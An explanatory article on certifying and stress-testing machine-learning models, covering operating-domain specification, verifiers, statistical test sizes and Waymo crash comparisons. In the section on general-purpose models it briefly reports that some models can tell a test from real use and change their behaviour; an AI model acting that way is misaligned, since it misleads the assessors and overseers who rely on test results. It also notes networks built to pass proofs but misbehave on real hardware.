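# Certifying and stress testing machine-learning models: which performance guarantees are achievable

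## What does it mean to certify a learned model?

To certify a machine-learning model is to show, before anyone relies on it, that it will perform acceptably in stated conditions. Certification is needed wherever a model's errors can hurt people, such as in cars, trains, aircraft, medical devices and power plants. Engineers have certified ordinary software for decades, using tests, reviews and sometimes mathematical proofs, but certifying learned models is a newer practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write that deep-learning systems still "largely lack formal guarantees on their behavior" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on a yearly contest between programs that try to prove facts about neural networks.

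A learned model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. It turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as "obstacle" or "no obstacle". Engineers collect examples labeled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the outputs match as many of those answers as possible, so nobody writes the rule that links input to output. In a neural network, the most common kind of learned model today, the function consists of layers of simple calculations, often with millions of parameters or more.

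### Why nobody can check it line by line

Programmers write ordinary software deductively, from rules, while a learning algorithm builds a model inductively, from data. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) illustrates the difference with the sine function. A programmer can compute a sine by adding the terms of a known series. A mathematician can then bound the error, and a tester can trace each branch of the code. A network that has learned the sine from sample points may be just as accurate, but it has no series or branches to inspect.

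The usual methods of checking fail for a practical reason too. One method is to go through every path a program can take, but Valentin (2022) points out in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* that a network often produces millions of intermediate values with no fixed meaning, and that these have too many combinations to enumerate. Engineers also can't repair a single error in the usual way. Wiesbrock (2026) observes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that when a network takes a cat for a dog, no line of code contains the mistake. Engineers can retrain the network, but retraining changes parameters that also affect every other image.

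The requirement itself can also be hard to state. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. No one has a formula that identifies exactly the images that contain a person from pixel values alone, which is largely why people use learning for the task.

### A detector for trains

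A railway might require the camera-based obstacle detector on a driverless train to miss at most, say, 1 obstacle in 1,000. Driverless metros have run for decades on closed tracks, behind platform doors. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, the French railway SNCF and other firms, explains that a train on an open line has to detect obstacles for itself. The research project safe.trAIn, the case study in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), set out to build a safety argument for a driverless regional train on such a line.

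Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, assessed obstacle detection for slow freight trains. They took one "no obstacle" signal with an obstacle present in ten million hours as tolerable, and assumed that a train meets an obstacle, or gets unusable images, twice a day. On that assumption, a detector that met the invented target of 1 miss in 1,000 would fail about once in 12,000 hours, some 800 times too often for a train that depends on it alone. From published failure figures, they concluded that any single detection channel of the time would miss at least 2 in 100, twenty times the invented target, so they proposed combining several.

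### The five parts of a guarantee

A guarantee about the detector has five parts: an environment, a specification, a threshold, a strength of evidence, and a set of assumptions. The first two come from the older field of formal verification. As Seshia and colleagues describe it, a verification program takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property, and outputs yes or no.

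The environment is the set of conditions in which the detector has to work, including which inputs occur and how often. Engineers define its limits with a written list of conditions (an operational design domain), but measured performance also depends on how often each input occurs. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both are correct for the mix they tested. With cats and dogs in the proportion found in Germany, about four to three, the accuracy is 90.7%. The train detector's miss rate likewise depends on the mix of people, cattle and fallen trees, and of sunshine and fog.

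The specification states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. "Report every obstacle" is imprecise because it doesn't define what counts as an obstacle. In *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*, Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023) note that generic object detectors have too few categories to cover everything that can end up on a railway line, and that pictures of such things are hard to get. The specification must also limit false alarms, because otherwise a detector could meet it by reporting an obstacle in every image.

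The threshold is the amount of failure the guarantee allows, and it needs a unit. One miss per 1,000 obstacles is different from one miss per 1,000 images, because the camera takes many images of each obstacle as the train approaches. Missing an obstacle in one image may be harmless, but the train will hit the obstacle if the model misses it in all of them.

How well a classifier performs is a separate question from how strong the evidence for its performance is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) gives the example of an assessor who asks for 90% confidence that a classifier's accuracy exceeds 0.999. More testing can raise the assessor's confidence that the classifier meets this threshold without changing the classifier's accuracy. A mathematical proof leaves no such doubt, provided its premises hold.

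Those premises, which the argument takes for granted, are its assumptions. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) notes that people who verify ordinary systems write down a model of the environment to make such assumptions explicit. Some are easy to overlook, such as exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that proofs about networks assume it, although the network on the train rounds its results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 as 1. They built networks that use such differences to behave well in the proof but badly on the actual hardware.

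### Average, worst-case and local claims

People who say that a detector "works" may mean any of three things.

- Average claim: the detector misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000, counted over the obstacles that the train actually meets.
- Worst-case claim: the detector never misses an obstacle in a stated set of images.
- Local claim: the detector's answer on one particular image survives small changes to that image. The permitted changes form the perturbation set, for example every pixel changed by at most a given amount.

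| | Average claim | Worst-case claim | Local claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Obstacles as often as they occur on the line | A set of images, whatever their frequency | One image and its perturbation set |
| Specification | "Obstacle" whenever one is present | "Obstacle" whenever one is present | Same output as on the unchanged image |
| Threshold | 1 miss in 1,000 | No miss | No change of output |
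| Evidence | A test on a sample, with a confidence level | A proof, or a run through every image if the set is small | A proof, or with some methods a confidence level |
| Typical assumption | Test obstacles resemble those in service | The images that matter are in the set | The changes that matter are in the perturbation set |

None of these claims implies either of the others. Suppose the stated set is 5,000 photographs of a dummy on a test track, the particular image is one of them, and there are three detectors.

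Detector A misses 1 obstacle in 2,000 in service, so the claim about its average performance holds. It also misses the dummy in a few of the photographs, and a slight change to the chosen image flips its answer.

Detector B's training examples included all 5,000 photographs, and it finds the dummy in every one. In service, it misses 1 obstacle in 50. A slight change to the chosen image flips its answer too. This does not violate the worst-case claim, because the altered copy is not one of the 5,000 photographs.

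Detector C has a fault that makes it output "no obstacle" for every image. Changing the chosen image cannot change the output, so the local claim holds even though the detector misses every obstacle.

If a worst-case claim covered every image of an obstacle, a detector that satisfied it would have a miss rate of zero. But nobody can write that set of images down. The local claim is formally a worst-case claim about a tiny set. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats it this way, requiring every input in a set D_in to give an output in a set D_out. Detector C can satisfy the local claim with wrong answers because the claim requires only the same answer as before.

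Models like Detector A, which are accurate on average but fragile around individual images, are common in practice. An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that the model gives a wrong answer. The altered input and the original can look identical to a person (*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, 2026).

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) test a standard network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes and classifies 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly. They then let every pixel change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%, and measured the share of images that the network still classified correctly whatever the change. That share was 0%. Such estimates come from attack programs, which may miss a harmful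 change, so they normally overestimate the network's robustness, but an estimate of zero cannot be too high. For the train, Gleirscher and colleagues describe two similar vehicles at a level crossing, only one of which the detector reports. They advise engineers to make sure that a network is free of such pairs before the statistical tests begin. This looks optimistic, given that Salvatore and colleagues conclude that after a decade of work networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

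### The vocabulary of evidence

Evidence for an average claim comes from a sample, and most of the mathematics requires the sample to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that no draw influences another and that every draw comes from the same distribution. For a test to be useful, that distribution has to be the operational distribution, the probabilities with which inputs occur in service. Railway data easily violate both conditions. A thousand video frames of one cow are closer to one observation than to a thousand, and a sample from July does not follow January's distribution.

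With an i.i.d. sample, a statistician can bound a model's true error. The bound usually takes the form given by Delseny and colleagues, in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error is no larger than the measured error plus a margin that depends on the sample size and δ. A confidence level, 1 − δ, of 95% means that if testers repeated the procedure on fresh samples, the bound would be true at least 95% of the time. The probability comes from the random draw of the sample, which may contain too few hard cases and make a poor detector look good. Confidence can also mean an assessor's degree of belief, as in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, where it starts from a prior opinion and changes as results come in. Delseny and colleagues warn that if the i.i.d. condition fails, a probabilistic assessment can be very misleading,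 especially for rare events. This warning applies to obstacle detection, where misses should be rare.

The tool for worst-case and local claims is a verifier, a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if it settles every property, given enough time. Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it confirms every true property, and they note that a search for failures meets this definition if it returns "true" whenever it finds none.

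Many practical verifiers are sound and incomplete. They calculate a region that contains every output the network could give, and if the whole region satisfies the condition, so does the network. If the region is too loose, the verifier fails to prove a true property and ends in the "don't know" state that *FAME* (2026) describes. Because a wrong answer is much worse than an inconclusive one, the contest that Ladner and colleagues run gives 10 points for a correct result, none for "unknown", and minus 150 for an error.

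### Certificates, stress tests and approvals

A certificate is a statement, backed by a proof or a statistical bound, that a specification holds for a given set or distribution of inputs. A stress test is a search for conditions in which the model fails. A single missed obstacle refutes a worst-case claim but not the average claim, which allows 1 miss in 1,000. A stress test that finds no failures may have missed the conditions that cause them.

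The two kinds of evidence can still be combined. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of robustness certificates, describes attacks and verification as approaching the same quantity from opposite sides. Suppose an attack program changes the detector's answer on 300 of 1,000 correctly classified images, and a sound verifier proves that the answer is stable on 550. Then between 550 and 700 of the images are stable, because neither the attack nor the verifier succeeded on the remaining 150.

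An approval is a regulator's decision that a product may go into use. Both everyday language and the literature blur the distinction between an approval and a certificate. Tambon and colleagues define certification as a third party's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements, whereas Delseny and colleagues use the word broadly, whether or not an outside authority is involved. A regulator may rely on other safeguards to approve a train whose detector has no mathematical certificate. It may also refuse a train if the proof for its detector is valid but covers the wrong property.

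## How is the operating environment specified?

Engineers can specify an operating environment as a list of conditions, a probability distribution over those conditions, or a set of allowed changes to given inputs. For the train detector, the list might include daylight, speeds up to 80 km/h, and fog with at least 200 metres of visibility. A distribution adds how often each condition occurs, such as fog in 3% of operating hours. A set of allowed changes might include darkening existing images by up to 10%.

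The choice of specification limits what engineers can claim later. With a list of conditions, they can claim that the detector finds every obstacle in all of them, provided they can turn those conditions into a set of images. An average claim, such as 1 miss in 1,000, also requires the distribution. A set of changes supports only local claims about the starting images, but it is by far the easiest to write precisely, because "every pixel changed by at most 3%" requires no knowledge of the railway.

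### Lists of conditions

The list is called the operational design domain (ODD), an idea from the car industry that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has adapted for learned components. Its 2024 guidance separates the conditions for a whole system from the ODD of the learned component inside it, because the system's conditions aren't detailed enough for engineers to choose training data. For example, engineers who know only that a train runs at dusk know little about how dark the images will be. EASA treats a correct and complete ODD as a prerequisite for good data.

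An ODD includes both the ranges of its parameters and the relations between them, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*). Without the relations, a list of ranges that includes both snow and 30 °C also allows them at the same time. Experts can usually state the ranges, but Christensen and colleagues consider some relations almost impossible to define beforehand, and say that the resulting ODDs are often incomplete.

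They propose to derive the ODD from recorded data instead. Every recorded condition xᵢ gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 further away. A new condition x then has the score

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If two recorded conditions each contribute 0.6 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers set this threshold using recorded conditions they held back and the share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If a condition known to lie outside the ODD scores too high, the algorithm narrows the bells around it. The method can capture relations that no expert wrote down, but it excludes valid conditions that are far from any recorded one. Repeated records of the same condition don't move the boundary,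 so the result still lists conditions without giving their probabilities.

A train may also meet conditions that its operational design domain (ODD) doesn't list. The standard ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions a vehicle may actually meet. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) notes that the target operational domain is often broader. A guarantee for the ODD doesn't cover conditions outside it, so a person or a monitoring system has to detect when the train leaves the ODD.

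### Adding probabilities

The two testers in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs measured 94% and 86% because their mixes of pictures differed. Neither needs new pictures to find the accuracy for Germany. Both have measured the separate rates for cats and for dogs, and can weight them by the real proportions:

4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% = 90.7%.

After this correction, each dog picture counts almost seven times as much as a cat picture, because the first tester used only 100 dogs and 900 cats. A few unrepresentative dog pictures can therefore shift the result, so Wiesbrock warns that reweighting changes the statistical significance of a test.

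Test data are complete if every relevant condition appears in them, and representative if each condition appears in proportion to its frequency in service. Both testers had data that were complete by species but not representative. A third tester with 1,000 cats and no dogs would have incomplete data, and reweighting could not fix that. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), EASA intends to ask applicants to show both properties, namely that their data follow the prescribed distribution and that the test set covers the whole ODD.

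Somebody has to prescribe that distribution, and for a railway it is far more complicated than the ratio of cats to dogs. Wiesbrock starts from an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations. He divides each property into classes, such as curves from "very curved" to "almost straight". Every combination of classes is then one category of scene, and each category needs a probability. Nobody could enter all these numbers by hand, so his method, the probabilistically extended ontology, asks the modeller for much less:

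1. The modeller enters how often each class occurs on its own, using weather records or railway statistics. For wind, it is enough to name a standard family of distributions and its parameters.
2. The modeller describes how properties depend on each other. Some dependencies are strict rules, such as no snow in warm weather. Others are rough tendencies, such as straighter track on faster lines.
3. An algorithm looks for a joint distribution that keeps all the frequencies from the first step and follows the dependencies as closely as possible. The modeller can add noise where a dependency is loose.
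4. A program draws categories from this distribution and fills in exact values, turning "fast", for example, into 87 km/h.

Suppose it snows 5% of the time and is cold 30% of the time. If snow and temperature were independent, it would snow in warm weather 3.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.7). The rule forbids snow in warm weather, so the algorithm assigns all the snow to cold weather. That leaves 25% for cold weather without snow and 70% for warm weather.

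The frequencies and the rule permit only one answer in this small case, but they usually permit many in larger ones, where the algorithm's choice among them is an assumption about the railway. Wiesbrock's demonstration has tracks of three to seven sections, along with signals, stations, woods, weather, and two roads with cars. He fills gaps with uniform distributions and ignores dependencies between the train and the cars, such as drivers slowing down before a crossing. The behaviour of cars at crossings is among the most important factors for an obstacle detector. Researchers in the AI-LOK project have rendered scenes from a rudimentary model of this kind in simulators, but an in-depth trial on a concrete AI system is still to come.

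It is also hard to decide how finely to divide the scenes. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep splitting categories until the detector is likely to fail equally often throughout each one. If "fog" covers both thin and thick fog, and the detector fails mainly in thick fog, the test also needs the right proportion of each. He concedes that hardly anyone could divide scenes this way systematically, but argues that a rough model is still better than none.

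Even if the distribution is specified perfectly, a system can meet a requirement on average and still perform unacceptably for one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system is required to miss at most one person in a hundred million. It misses one in ten billion light-skinned people and two in a hundred million dark-skinned people. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in a hundred million, so the system roughly meets the requirement. Wiesbrock proposes setting the limit for each group separately and testing each on the part of the distribution that covers that group.

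### Measuring whether test data fit

Comparing test data with the environment is simple when both distributions are known. One measure that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two shares in each category. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no categories in common. The distance from the German mix is 0.33 for the tester with 900 cats and 0.47 for the tester with 900 dogs.

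If the pictures within each category are typical, the error in the measured accuracy is at most the distance times the gap in accuracy between the best and worst categories. For the first tester, this is 0.33 × 10 percentage points, or 3.3 points, which is the difference between 94% and 90.7%. For the train, if the detector misses every obstacle in some rare condition, a distance of 0.05 means the measured miss rate could be too low by up to 5 percentage points, fifty times the 0.1% that the railway allows.

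In practice, nobody knows the true distribution. Five factors with two values each (clear or adverse weather, day or night, and so on) produce 32 categories, and ten factors with three values each would produce 59,049, most of them rare. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore estimate the distribution from the available records under a range of prior assumptions, and report the distance as an interval. If the interval is wide, the engineers should collect more data from operation.

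The broadest trial of such tools comes from MLEAP, a two-year research project for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. In *MLEAP*, the 2024 summary of the project's final report, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identify more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. They tried academic methods and off-the-shelf tools on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks such as transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and keeping drones clear of other aircraft.

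Ideally, a tool would isolate the factors one by one, but none that Galibert and colleagues tested isolated even a subset of them, largely because most had been designed for other purposes. The methods gave some information about tables and images, but no helpful results for speech. Galibert and colleagues call this information "fuzzy" and say that it requires rigorous expert analysis, although they found the results encouraging overall and dismissed few methods. An applicant's statement that a dataset is representative therefore still rests heavily on expert judgement. Galibert and colleagues recommend using the ODD to decide which data to collect, and the trained model's errors to find what is missing.

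### From fog to pixels

People describe an environment in words such as "fog" and "glare", but the detector receives pixel values. A two-megapixel colour camera delivers six million numbers per image, and fog can't be defined as a range of values for any of them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies runway detection, observes that the limits engineers set for a whole system don't always match the boundaries that matter in the data. For example, low sun on wet rails may fall well within a railway's listed operating conditions and still produce images unlike any in the training data.

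Simulators turn a description of a scene into an image, so engineers can sample scenes in the right proportions and count failures, although the result strictly applies only to rendered images. A proof has to cover a whole set of images at once, which a generative model can supply. This is a network that takes a few numbers, such as the distance to an obstacle and the brightness, and outputs the matching image. Engineers connect this network to the detector, and a verifier treats the two as one large network whose inputs are physical conditions.

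*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies this idea to brightness and motion blur. Its method compresses driving images with these effects into a small number of values, and the verifier checks the driving network over regions of those values.

The proof then depends on the image generator. Many earlier studies used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which take random numbers with no physical meaning as part of their input. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), a GAN varied the background of its images far more than the camera would. The calculated robustness intervals were 1.9 to 69 times wider with the GAN than with a model that produces a single image for each situation. Using a single image makes the proof easier but leaves out the changes in light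 and weather that the proof should cover.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use an image generator with no random input. Its images vary only with a few physical quantities such as lighting, so a range for each quantity corresponds to a definite set of images. On an emergency braking task with colour images, which nobody had verified before, their program classified over 80% of the starting situations, either proving them safe or marking them unsafe after finding a failure.

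However, they trained the generator on images from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that a guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the image model is faithful. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) makes faithfulness an explicit assumption: for every situation and every variation in the surroundings, the generator can produce an image within a distance ε of the real one. If ε were known, a proof that covered all the generated images, and all changes to them up to size ε, would also cover the real images. But the assumption applies to every image the camera could ever take, so no finite collection of photographs can prove that ε is large enough, although a single photograph can show that it is too small. A larger ε, or a generator that can produce more varied images, makes the assumption more likely to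 hold but the proof harder.

### Environments that resist specification

Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the environment. For a railway, they can still specify much of it from fixed tracks, timetables and decades of weather records. An open conversation with a language model has no comparable limits. People can ask about anything, and they choose each question in light of the last answer. They also find new uses as models improve, so past questions are a poor guide to what people will ask later.

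Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the risks of general-purpose models have been "intractable" to evaluate because the models have too many applications and no defined range of use. A developer can still report how often a model fails on a fixed list of prompts, but to estimate how often it fails for users, the developer would need to know what users will ask and how often. A worst-case claim can cover a precisely defined set of inputs, such as every text up to a given length, but that set includes every attempt to trick the model within that length, and hardly any useful claim is true of the whole set.

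Even a test that copies real conversations in the right proportions may not reproduce the operating environment. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about an international scientific assessment, reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. For such a model, being tested is a condition that affects behaviour, and it can be present throughout the test but absent in service.

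Khlaaf proposes defining an ODD for each application of a general-purpose model. A railway that used such a model only to answer timetable questions could log the questions, sort them into categories and estimate how often each category occurs. It could then make a claim about the model's average performance on timetable questions, but that claim would not apply to the same model used for another task.

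## How much testing shows that failures are rare?

Once a railway has specified how often each kind of obstacle occurs, testers can sample obstacles in those proportions, run the detector on each one and count the misses. The mathematics is exact and doesn't depend on what is inside the detector, so it works as well for a network with billions of parameters as for one with a hundred. But halving the miss rate that testers want to show roughly doubles the number of tests they need.

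### Counting misses

Suppose the detector misses an obstacle with probability p. It then finds n independent obstacles in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, a run of 100 successes has a probability of 90%, so it is weak evidence of anything better. Testers who want 95% confidence need a run so long that a detector at the limit would achieve it only 5% of the time:

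(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.001, this gives 2,995 tests after rounding up. A detector with a higher miss rate is even less likely to find all 2,995 obstacles, so testers who require a perfect score will accept an unsatisfactory detector at most 5% of the time. For small p, n is approximately 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If the detector misses k obstacles, the testers calculate the miss rate at which the probability of k or fewer misses would be 5%. That rate is the upper end of a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a proportion.

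| Misses | Tests needed to show at most 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound if there were 2,995 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 1.6 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 2.1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 7,752 | 2.6 in 1,000 |

Good detectors often fail a test that allows no misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, half the maximum the railway allows, passes only 22% of the time. At 1 in 10,000 it passes 74% of the time, and it needs a rate of about 1 in 58,000 to pass 95% of the time. A railway whose detector is only somewhat better than the target should plan a longer test that allows a few misses.

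Testers have to choose the length of the test in advance. Suppose they start with 2,995 obstacles, extend the test to 4,742 if the detector misses one, and extend it to 6,294 if it misses a second. Each row of the table is correct on its own, but a detector with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 now has three chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 9.4%.

### Testing each condition separately

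These bounds apply to the average over all conditions. If 3% of obstacles appear in fog, a sample of 2,995 contains about 90 of them, and detecting all 90 shows only that the miss rate in fog is below 33 in 1,000. To show that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each of ten conditions, the testers need 2,995 obstacles from each condition, or 29,950 in total.

Each of those ten results has a 5% risk of error. To be 95% confident that all ten are true, testers can limit the risk to 0.5% in each condition, which takes 5,296 tests per condition and 52,960 in total. Finer divisions quickly become impractical, since testing each of the 59,049 combinations of ten three-valued factors to the basic standard of 2,995 obstacles would take 177 million obstacles. A single train would need about four years to meet just 2,995 obstacles at the two encounters a day that Gleirscher and colleagues assumed.

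### One failure in a billion hours

Some targets are far stricter than the railway's. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a limit of one failure in a billion hours for critical aircraft functions such as flight control. The rule of three also works for hours, so it would take about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure to show that a system meets this limit. That is about 342,000 years of nonstop flying for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft.

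Butler and Finelli argued in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that no statistical method avoids the need for this much testing. Redundancy would reduce it only if engineers could assume that the redundant parts fail independently. For example, if two detectors each fail once in 32,000 hours, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing each of them takes only 11 years. But thick fog may make both fail at once, and to find out how often they fail together, engineers would have to test the pair for as long as a single system.

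Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by calculating how well a long run without failures predicts future reliability. If an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of 10,000 more is therefore one half. The assessor can expect about as much failure-free operation as they have already seen, which is far less than a billion hours. To claim more, they need strong beliefs from other sources, and those beliefs also need evidence.

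Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Simulation can reduce the number of runs by concentrating on dangerous situations, but the estimated failure rate then depends on how realistic the simulator is.

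### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US urban areas, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That total does not mean they have nearly passed Kalra and Paddock's test. The test allows no deaths, while Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and the national death rate includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same places, which takes far fewer miles because injuries are much more common than deaths.

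| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row comes from only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Three crashes are enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower, because its exact 95% interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21. The evidence for single cities can be much weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, with a 15% chance of having none.

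The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Its designers had to make the two sets of records measure the same thing:

- Crashes in the human records involve 1.8 vehicles on average. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles on both sides, because dividing human crashes by the miles of all vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe.
- Drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 75% instead of 82%.
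- Waymo weights the human crash rates by where its cars drive, since dense districts have more crashes. It can't do the same for time of day because the human mileage data are yearly averages.

Injury counts also depend on how many people are in the car. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so it will cause fewer injuries than an occupied one even if it drives no better.

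An independent comparison avoids part of this problem by counting crashes whether or not anyone was hurt. For *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the crash reports that US law requires from operators of automated vehicles and removed duplicates and incidents that didn't qualify, which left 736. They read each description and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of these crashes to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 64 of the crashes in that 22% involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

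Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and that the method is unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. Their results also vary by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure means almost nothing because human drivers would average only two or three crashes over the distance Waymo drove there, which Collision Repair Mag puts at about 555,000 miles.

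Both comparisons are good evidence that these cars crash less than human drivers on the streets where they operate. Neither could have certified the cars before use, because the evidence was collected while they were carrying the public. Waymo states that it uses other methods to decide whether a software release is safe enough beforehand, and uses the crash data to check those decisions afterwards. The miles also span several years and many software changes, whereas the simple bounds apply to one fixed version. The distance is still far too short to demonstrate ultra-high reliability. At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours, less than half a percent of the 3 billion hours that the aviation target requires.

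Operators of autonomous vehicles can limit the risk of gathering evidence in service by starting with a few vehicles and adding more as operation without failures supports a tighter bound. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes this approach, called "confidence bootstrapping".

### Starting from what the assessor believes

An assessor usually wants to know how likely it is that a particular detector is good. The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure, and the probability that a detector that passed is good can be very different from 95%. Suppose manufacturers submit 100 bad detectors, which fail slightly more often than 1 time in 1,000, and five excellent ones. About five of the bad detectors will pass the 2,995 tests by luck, along with nearly all of the excellent ones, so about half of the detectors that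 pass are bad.

In Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a prior, a probability for each possible miss rate, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior. An assessor might use earlier tests and the quality of the engineering to defend the statement "I am 90% sure that the detector meets its design target", but not a precise probability distribution over every miss rate from 0 to 1.

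In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend. The method then considers every prior that fits those statements and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Say the design target is t, the assessor believes with probability a that the detector meets it, and the claim to be supported is that the miss rate is at most b, a looser limit. If there are no misses, the worst prior puts probability a exactly at t, because a detector that only just meets its target is less likely to produce a perfect score than a better one. It puts the remaining 1 − a just above b, where the claim is false but a perfect score is as likely as it can be. After n successes, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

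a(1 − t)ⁿ ÷ [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ].

If the design target is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and the claim is a rate of no more than 1 in 1,000, an assessor who is initially 90% confident that the system meets the design target reaches 95% confidence in the claim after 830 tests without a failure. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 3,270. The difference comes entirely from the assessor's confidence before the test, so a railway that wants to rely on 830 tests has to justify the 90%.

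The worst prior also depends on the claim being assessed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) work out the worst prior for a different claim, that the software will handle the next m cases without failing. They stress that a prior that is conservative for one claim, set of observations or statistical model need not be conservative for another.

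### What a vague failure record hides

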